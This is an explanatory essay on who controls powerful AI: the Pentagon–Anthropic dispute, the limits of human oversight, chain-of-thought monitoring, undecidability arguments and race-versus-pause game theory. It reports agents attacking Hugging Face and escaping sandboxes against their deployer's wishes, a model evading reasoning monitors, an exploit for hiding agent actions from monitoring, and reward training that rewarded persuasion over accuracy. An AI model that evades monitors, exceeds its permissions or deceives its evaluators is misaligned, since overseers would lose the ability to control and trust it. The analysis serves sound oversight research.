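The Pentagon had a serious argument on its side, and this was not a coup. *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military tech*, a Fox News column by a writer who spent decades at the Pentagon, supports limits on surveillance and wants a human involved in every decision to kill. But it objects to a private company having an effective veto over national defence. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The objection is strong where an elected government acts within the law. It is weaker where a supplier builds in rules that courts and parliament have approved, because the supplier is then not making its own policy.

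Sharing powerful systems among more groups makes it harder for one group to dominate the others, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will misuse its system or lose control of it. Some people therefore think a single well-guarded project would be safer. That would reduce the number of possible accidents, but it would give the project's leaders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Giving courts, legislators and auditors access to the model, without handing out copies, would partly avoid this trade-off.

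A model can refuse to help with a coup only if it recognises one. During a disputed election, both sides may claim to be defending the constitution. If the model misjudges which side is lawful, it could block a lawful government or help an unlawful one. Developers could reduce the danger by having it refuse a few clear-cut requests, such as hiding orders from the courts, and leave disputed cases to people.

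### Is the real question which people control others?

Many people who doubt that machines will take over say we should instead ask which people will use AI to control others. The evidence so far gives them considerable support. Amazon set the thresholds in its warehouses, Uber chose how to look for fraud, and the dispute over Claude was between a company and a government. Asking about the software's goals would have been a distraction in all three cases.

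The claim fails when the deployer can't reliably direct the system either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face against OpenAI's wishes. Nobody at OpenAI was using AI to control Hugging Face. Their ownership of the agents settles who is responsible, but it doesn't explain how the attack happened or how to prevent another.

Even a successful coup might not leave its leader in charge. A dictator with a human army can set officers to watch one another, and can learn from a general that a minister is lying. If he has replaced them all with AI, he depends on AI systems to tell him whether his AI systems are loyal. He would also have given them weapons and removed the people who might have helped him switch them off. A system with its own aims could obey him until he had done both. Secret loyalties in AI systems, which can help one person seize power, can also be used against another. For example,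 a president may buy an AI army that secretly obeys its manufacturer.

A successful AI-enabled coup would be some evidence of obedience, since the systems would have been able to take over a country and would have handed it to the leader who gave the order. But the leader and the systems would have needed the same things during the coup, so their obedience then would be little evidence of how they would respond when he later tried to restrict or replace them.

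A deployer may be unable to stop using an AI system quickly, even if the system does nothing to resist. Toh and Mullins wrote that months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Media reports described the military struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Claude did not control the Pentagon, but the military had become dependent on a supplier, the last hazard in the table above.

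Someone might also give up control on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who think reducing human control would be good, and people so attached to an AI system that they want to free it from its restrictions. A person who released a system for such reasons would gain no power over others through it. It is very uncertain how common these motives are and whether anyone could act on them successfully.

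For most AI systems in use today, the right question is which people control others through them. That question still matters for more capable systems, but answering it is not enough unless the deployer can change the system's goal, see whether the change worked, and stop the system if it didn't.

### Who chooses for a self-taught system?

When a system learns by trial and error, people choose the simulator or other environment it practises in, what earns a reward, and when it may leave that environment. These early choices shape the system that any later deployer gets.

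In the published experiments, the researchers made all three choices, while a large company divides them among more people. None of the 21 control relationships that Carlucci and colleagues list covers the choice of simulator or reward, though they studied agents at work, not agents in training. Engineers presumably treat many of these choices as technical. Yet an engineer who puts simulated customers into the training world and rewards sales is deciding that the system will learn to influence people.

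Whoever chooses the reward also creates its loopholes, usually without knowing what they are. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A company that later bought such a system as a research assistant would also get this skill at persuasion, and might never learn where it came from. If the system then caused harm, responsibility could be hard to trace among the developer, the firm that built the product, the deployer and the user.

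Some self-taught systems take over part of the first two choices. In SPADE, the model writes its own training worlds, including their scoring, while the researchers choose the rule that rewards it for writing them. This makes training cheaper, but it could let a system influence the tests that people use to judge it. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a separate set of tests that the model didn't help write. Hidden loyalties might also be harder to find, because no finished set of training examples exists to inspect beforehand. An auditor would have to examine the reward and the tasks the model had set itself.

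In Carlucci and colleagues' model, an executive-level safety officer decides how widely a system may be used. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a decision about release would have come too late. They became dangerous when somebody gave them tools and a network they could escape from. For agents like these, the important decision is who may first connect them to real systems, and that decision may fall to whoever sets up a test.

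The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would keep learning for years after release, which would let deployers and users help choose the reward. The owner of a fitness assistant might tell it to care more about sleep than about weight. But the system in use in June would no longer be quite the one somebody approved in January. Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company replaces a model, its monitoring may still be tuned to the old one. If an agent kept learning, its monitoring could gradually become outdated in the same way, without an upgrade to prompt a check. A deployer could have a copy of the agent do the learning and put the copy to work only after testing it, but the agent in use would then adapt more slowly and always be somewhat out of date.

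## Can human oversight keep pace?

People can approve each of an agent's actions in advance, watch the agent at work and step in when something looks wrong, or check its records afterwards. Engineers often call the person a "human in the loop" in the first case and a "human on the loop" in the second.

A manager who approves every order from the furniture company's purchasing agent can stop a bad one before the company pays, but the agent has to wait for her. If she only watches, the agent can work at full speed, but she has to spot a bad order in time to cancel it. An accountant who audits the orders a week later has time to think, but the company has already paid. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" only for steps people take before or during an action, so the audit doesn't count as control over the orders it covers, though it can improve later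 ones.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) gives him as an example of a human in the loop, and objects that policymakers now use looser phrases to move people further from the machines. Petrov had very little time but only one alarm to consider, whereas someone overseeing an AI agent can face hundreds of decisions an hour.

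### One reviewer and a thousand actions

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each action can check 180 an hour if she takes no breaks. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, she can check 18% of them. The table shows what happens if she spends longer on each action.

| Time per check | Checks per hour | Share of 1,000 actions | Reviewers needed to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 18% | 6 |
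| 2 minutes | 30 | 3% | 34 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 167 |

One person spending 20 seconds on each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would need about 98 hours to look at them all, which is longer than the break-in lasted.

A reviewer may also look at a harmful action without noticing that it is harmful. If she sees 18% of the harmful actions and recognises half of those, she catches only 9%.

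### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on doctors who examine tissue samples, describes a common way to measure it. After someone makes a correct judgement, researchers show them wrong advice from a machine and record whether they switch to it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a similar test that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

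In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. The cadets also, sensibly, switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public barely made this distinction.

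These results suggest that training helps but don't prove it, because the cadets took the test three years after the public and may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Both groups also kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, since, judging by the trial counts, it seems to include people who already agreed with the advice. Distrust can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the output of the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane.

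Medical experiments have found much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
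|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but radiologists might miss a larger share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

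Having an AI system explain its answers doesn't reliably keep people from trusting it too much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer more to the system when its answers are harder to check.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks close to their real work, and three other studies of such experts found only weak bias.

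*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

People who know the subject and care about the result therefore seem to make better reviewers. Staying that careful through hundreds of routine actions a day is hard, especially when nearly all are fine. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on existing research and 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders might detect a loss of control. They concluded that as agents prove useful, operators review them less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually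 hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This conclusion is expert judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the experiments.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army was using a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants. According to the summary of their account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point. The publications' sources said intelligence staff knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

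In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural. At that speed, ten officers could check 37,000 names in less than three eight-hour days. Spending half an hour on each name would take them about 230 days.

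The army disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to The Conversation, it also said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Meyer notes that the sources were anonymous and that Fortune could not verify their claims. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

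The 20-second figure is therefore weak evidence about how the army as a whole worked. But even if the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer is correct, review would not be a strong safeguard. If commanders accept one wrong name in ten, an officer can follow the rules carefully and still approve people who should not be on the list. Under either explanation, people decided how much checking was enough.

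Armies adopt these systems partly because the systems reduce the number of staff they need. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using a system called Maven, matched the targeting performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Adding enough reviewers to examine every target closely would undo much of that reduction in staff.

### Sampling, slower agents and AI reviewers

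A reviewer who can't check everything can check a random sample. If she checks 180 of an agent's 1,000 actions and one of the 1,000 is harmful, she has an 18% chance of seeing it. If ten are harmful, her chance of seeing at least one is 86%. Sampling is a low-effort way to find harmful actions that an agent repeats, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous act, which may be over before she sees it.

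She could instead review only the actions that are hard to undo. If 50 of the 1,000 delete data, spend money or contact outsiders, she has 72 seconds for each. Nobody then checks the other 950, so the company depends on having chosen the right 50.

Slowing the agent to 180 actions an hour would let her check every action, but work that now takes the agent an hour would take more than five and a half. The company would lose most of the speed it was paying for, and a competitor might not accept the same delay.

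The same delay slows a faster agent proportionally more. Suppose one agent needs 100 hours to do a job and another needs one hour. If each must also wait for ten one-hour approvals, the slower agent's total time rises by 10%, to 110 hours, while the faster agent's rises from one hour to 11. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that institutions could hold back even a superintelligent system. The paper accepts that events could still move quickly in purely digital settings, where a system can test its ideas and gain access without waiting for anything physical. The argument also assumes that the system can't act without the approvals, but OpenAI's agents could in July.

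AI reviewers can keep up with any number of agents if a company pays for enough computing power. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began using AI to monitor all outside use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a figure.

People still have to check the actions that the AI reviewer flags. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 2% of harmless ones. In an average hour it flags about 21 actions, and only about one flag in 23 is correct. A person now has nearly three minutes to check each flag, up from 20 seconds, but may get used to dismissing flags because most are wrong.

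An AI reviewer can also share the agent's blind spots, as OpenAI's grader may have done with the hospital-bed data. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping human judges use an AI system that is usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. Companies could measure the problem by slipping known mistakes into the work under review and counting how many the people and the AI reviewers catch. This would take some of their time, but they would no longer have to guess how good the review is.

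### Can developers still read a model's reasoning?

All these methods work better if the reviewer can see why an agent is doing something. The chain of thought often shows this, as it did in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. But it isn't a complete record of a model's calculations, and developers can't assume that it will stay informative. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

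The reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests where it was told to avoid detection, Astra succeeded.

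OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

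That is encouraging, but the two findings are hard to separate. If the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, there could be fewer flags partly because that reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

Astra's design raised a further worry. Its "looped" architecture passes information through the same parts of the network several times, so a model can do more work before it writes anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow how their models reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

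Learning without human examples could make AI systems harder to oversee. People can read a language model's chain of thought because the model learned to write from people. A system that learned entirely from its own experience might have no reason to think in words, and its developers would have to find another way to see what it was planning.

### Is oversight impossible in principle?

Some researchers argue that no amount of staff or readable reasoning would let people oversee a far more capable system. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives the most mathematical version of this argument. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

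No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. Suppose one could. If we added a harmful instruction to the end of a program that does no harm while it runs, the combined program would harm people only if the original one stopped. Checking the combined program for harm would then reveal whether the original stops, which Turing proved no program can determine in every case.

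For example, a very short program could check each even number above 2 in turn and do something harmful if it found one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have believed for centuries that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can currently prove that the program is harmless.

The proof shows that no test can be right about all programs, but some programs can still be checked. One that adds two numbers and prints the answer, for example, is plainly safe. A cautious inspector could also reject the number-checking program because it contains a harmful instruction, without finding out whether that instruction would ever run. This inspector would reject some harmless programs but would not have to approve a dangerous one.

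Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as much as possible before stopping. At the time of their paper, nobody had proved whether about 40 programs of one small size would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case of that size. People settled these particular cases even though there is still no general method, and slightly larger programs remain unsolved.

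Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove how restricted programs will behave, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligent system would be useless under such restrictions, because helping with epidemics or poverty requires it to take in information about almost anything. This is a serious objection to verifying the whole system, but people might not need to do that. On a power grid, engineers could leave the AI system unverified and pass its commands through a small, separate program that they had proved would never overload a line. This approach requires people to say exactly what must not happen, so it would not work for a system that gives political advice, because nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice.

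Later papers describe the limit more precisely. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that developers could build systems that always stop, which would make their properties checkable in principle but would not make the systems safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no checker can be at once infallible, able to judge every system, and fast enough to use. Developers may therefore have to accept a checker that often answers "don't know", and keep switched off any system it can't judge.

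In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) points out that nobody has proved that people could control a superintelligent system. He concludes, more broadly, that people can at best hope for "safer AI", never completely safe AI. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a program as simple as one that plays noughts and crosses.

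No technology is completely safe, but Yampolskiy argues that partial safety is not enough when one failure could end humanity. Small risks add up over time. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to 63% over a century, and even 0.1% comes to almost 10%. This is a reason to make the risk very small or not to build the system, but it doesn't show that the risk can't be made small.

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre says that meaningful control requires people to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He compares people overseeing a much faster AI to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. In what felt to the executive like one 40-hour week, each employee would do 2,000 hours of work, about a year's worth. By the time the executive had read a report and replied,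 the company would have moved on.

Aguirre argues that controlling an AI system that is faster and better at strategy than people would be a contest, and that people would lose it. He says that even a system that wanted to help would be too fast and complicated for people to direct meaningfully, and that competition would push companies to hand over decisions anyway. In the off-switch game, a system that is usually right gains little by deferring to a person who is often wrong, which supports part of his argument.

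It can be hard for people to judge the decisions of a system more capable than they are. In its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that some expert commentators took for a mistake, and it went on to win. A human supervisor with a veto might well have blocked that move. The result of the game eventually showed that the move was sound, but someone overseeing an AI system in a hospital or an army may have to decide before there is any result. Systems that learn without human examples are likely to make more unfamiliar decisions, both good and bad.

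The comparison with a slow executive leaves out some of the ways people already control organisations they don't fully understand. Shareholders rarely follow a company's daily work, but they can set limits, hire auditors and dismiss the managers. However, auditors are about as capable as the managers they check. Researchers don't yet know whether people could use weaker AI systems to check a much stronger one.

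Aguirre allows that controlling superintelligence might be technically possible if developers used formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about building such systems quickly than as a claim that oversight must always fail.

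### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a loan or a job and managing the safety of an electricity supply. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that something is wrong and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. A stricter rule applies to some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although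 the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under European safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not cover a European army's version of Lavender. It also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, probably including tests like the ones that led to the attack on Hugging Face. For the systems it does cover, Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many actions one person may oversee. A bank could give a trained employee the power to overrule its lending software but only 20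 seconds for each applicant. Regulators and courts would then have to decide whether that oversight was effective.

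## Can people still choose to slow down or stop?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to those who develop and govern it, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Others think competition has already taken the choice away, because if one company or country slows down, another will take the lead, so even those who would rather stop keep going. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

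The two positions are partly compatible. A developer that races because its rivals do is still making a choice, though its alternatives may be worse for it. The practical question is how much the first developer to slow down would lose, and whether anyone can reduce that loss.

### A race between two developers

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them.

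| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

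If an inspector catches a racer with probability p and imposes a penalty of 4, racing against a developer that pauses is worth 4 − 4p on average, compared with 3 for pausing. Racing against another racer is worth 1 − 4p on average, compared with 0 for pausing. In both cases, pausing is better when the chance of detection is above 25%.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the inspections. A developer gains 1 by racing in this game, so the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 1 to deter racing. A penalty of 2 is enough only if the inspector catches more than half of all racers. A penalty of less than 1 isn't enough even if the inspector catches all of them.

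The game happens only once, whereas real developers deal with one another for years. If A cheated and B never paused again in response, A would gain 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. That prospect could keep both pausing without an inspector, but not if winning once would put A permanently ahead. Real developers can also slow down partially, misjudge what their rivals are doing, and face more than one rival. The payoff of 4 for winning also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built.

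### Does the danger itself deter racing?

Suppose racing can cause a loss of control that lowers each developer's payoff by 10, and the chance of this is 15% if only one developer races. (Roussel and colleagues use 15% in their own model, based on surveys of experts.) The expected loss is 1.5, so racing while the other developer pauses is now worth 2.5. That is less than the 3 each gets from pausing together, so neither developer has a reason to break a joint pause.

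If B is already racing, A's better choice depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If it doesn't, A's expected loss from disaster is 1.5 whether it races or pauses, and racing is still better by 1. This is true however bad the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which whoever comes second has no chance of controlling the outcome. But if A's racing adds an independent 15% chance of disaster, the total chance rises to about 28%. Racing is then worth about −1.8 and pausing −1.5, so A should pause even though B won't.

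Two developers with separate models and separate security teams probably create more danger than one, so one developer seems unlikely to cancel out the other's restraint completely. But the case for restraint gets weaker as more developers join the race. With the same numbers, a tenth developer would add only about 3.5 percentage points to the risk, and it could reasonably conclude that holding back would change little.

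Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states, one of which is ahead. If both fear disaster enough, both pause. If they fear it somewhat less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The leader may also pause while the other state races to overtake it. When both fear losing the race more than disaster, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. A larger prize for the winner makes a pause less likely, and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes one more likely.

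The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this model to criticise American policy. It argues that when President Trump says "whoever wins AI, wins", he assumes the largest possible prize for the winner, which makes an agreement hardest to reach. It also argues that a trailing state will stop racing if it fears disaster more, but not if it has fewer chips. The claim about chips seems too strong, because in the model the trailing state races partly for the chance to overtake, and having fewer chips makes overtaking less likely.

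The model shows that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but it doesn't show that this is true today. Roussel and colleagues say the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as more people recognize the danger.

### What companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models, and dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-developer game predicts this behavior.

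The summer's incidents then prompted both leading companies to stop some of their work. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. OpenAI paused again in September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. In November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pre-training of its next model.

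| Decision | Who bore the cost | How long it lasted | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | The public, if the risk rose | No end date | The text of the policy |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | OpenAI | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Little beyond OpenAI's statements |
| Anthropic halts tests and some training (August) | Anthropic | Several weeks | Little beyond Anthropic's statements |
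| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | OpenAI | 11 days | Little beyond OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI, and customers who wanted the model | Open-ended | Whether the model is on sale, but not how it did in tests |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | Neither the original starting date nor the new one |

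These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. OpenAI stopped work on its best models without knowing whether its rivals would do the same, and it later said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But each pause that has ended lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so pausing may have hurt OpenAI's business less than carrying on.

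OpenAI also kept selling its other models. On 2 December it agreed to offer its GPT-6 models, including Astra, through a coding tool owned by SpaceX (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

Anthropic's delay is a better test of voluntary restraint because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. It also seems to go further than the February policy requires, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

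Six weeks is also short given how much Anthropic has sped up. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company could stop for six weeks out of every twelve and still match its progress of the year before.

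Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, which is some reason to believe that the company really did postpone something.

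### Who wants a slowdown?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic damage.

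Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He linked his phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name. Signing a letter takes little effort and delays no model, so it is weaker evidence than the pauses of what a company would give up.

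Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, and that OpenAI promised to let evaluators in too. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, after OpenAI's September pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

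Trump's refusal costs American companies nothing in the short run, but if he is wrong about the danger, people in many other countries will share the consequences. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, argues in the Mail & Guardian that governments and companies are asking the rest of the world to bear the risks of their AI race.

Amodei doesn't want a complete stop either. He calls it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and because he thinks AI can be built safely and do great good. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail.

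Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. They could therefore slow down for a few months without falling behind, but slowing down for many years would require China's agreement or some way to hold China back. Nobody knows how much time is needed, and a country that plans for a one-year slowdown could find out too late that it needed ten years.

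### How smart is too smart?

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people could not understand it. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold of ability. They argue that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind careless ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). In the two-developer game, such standards would mean that neither developer has to pause alone.

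Setting a limit requires a way to measure models, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

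Perplexity would be a poor measure of how capable a system is if it learns without human examples. AlphaGo Zero played Go better than any human, although it could not predict text. Reinforcement learning can also make a language model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of what people write. If a legal limit relied mostly on perplexity, developers would have a reason to improve their models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

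### Can outsiders check a slowdown?

Verification was easier for some earlier agreements. The New Indian Express column notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but did not ban underground tests. Later American and Soviet agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a new model, however, looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

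OpenAI paused training on 20 September but didn't announce it until the 25th. It resumed on 1 October and disclosed this only on the 23rd, so for three weeks anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought the pause was still going on. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have agents attack its defences, and that it then closed the routes they found out of their sandboxes and onto the internet.

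Evaluators inside a company could close this gap if they can see training schedules and computer logs. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that companies are not giving them the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also need continued access after they report. METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

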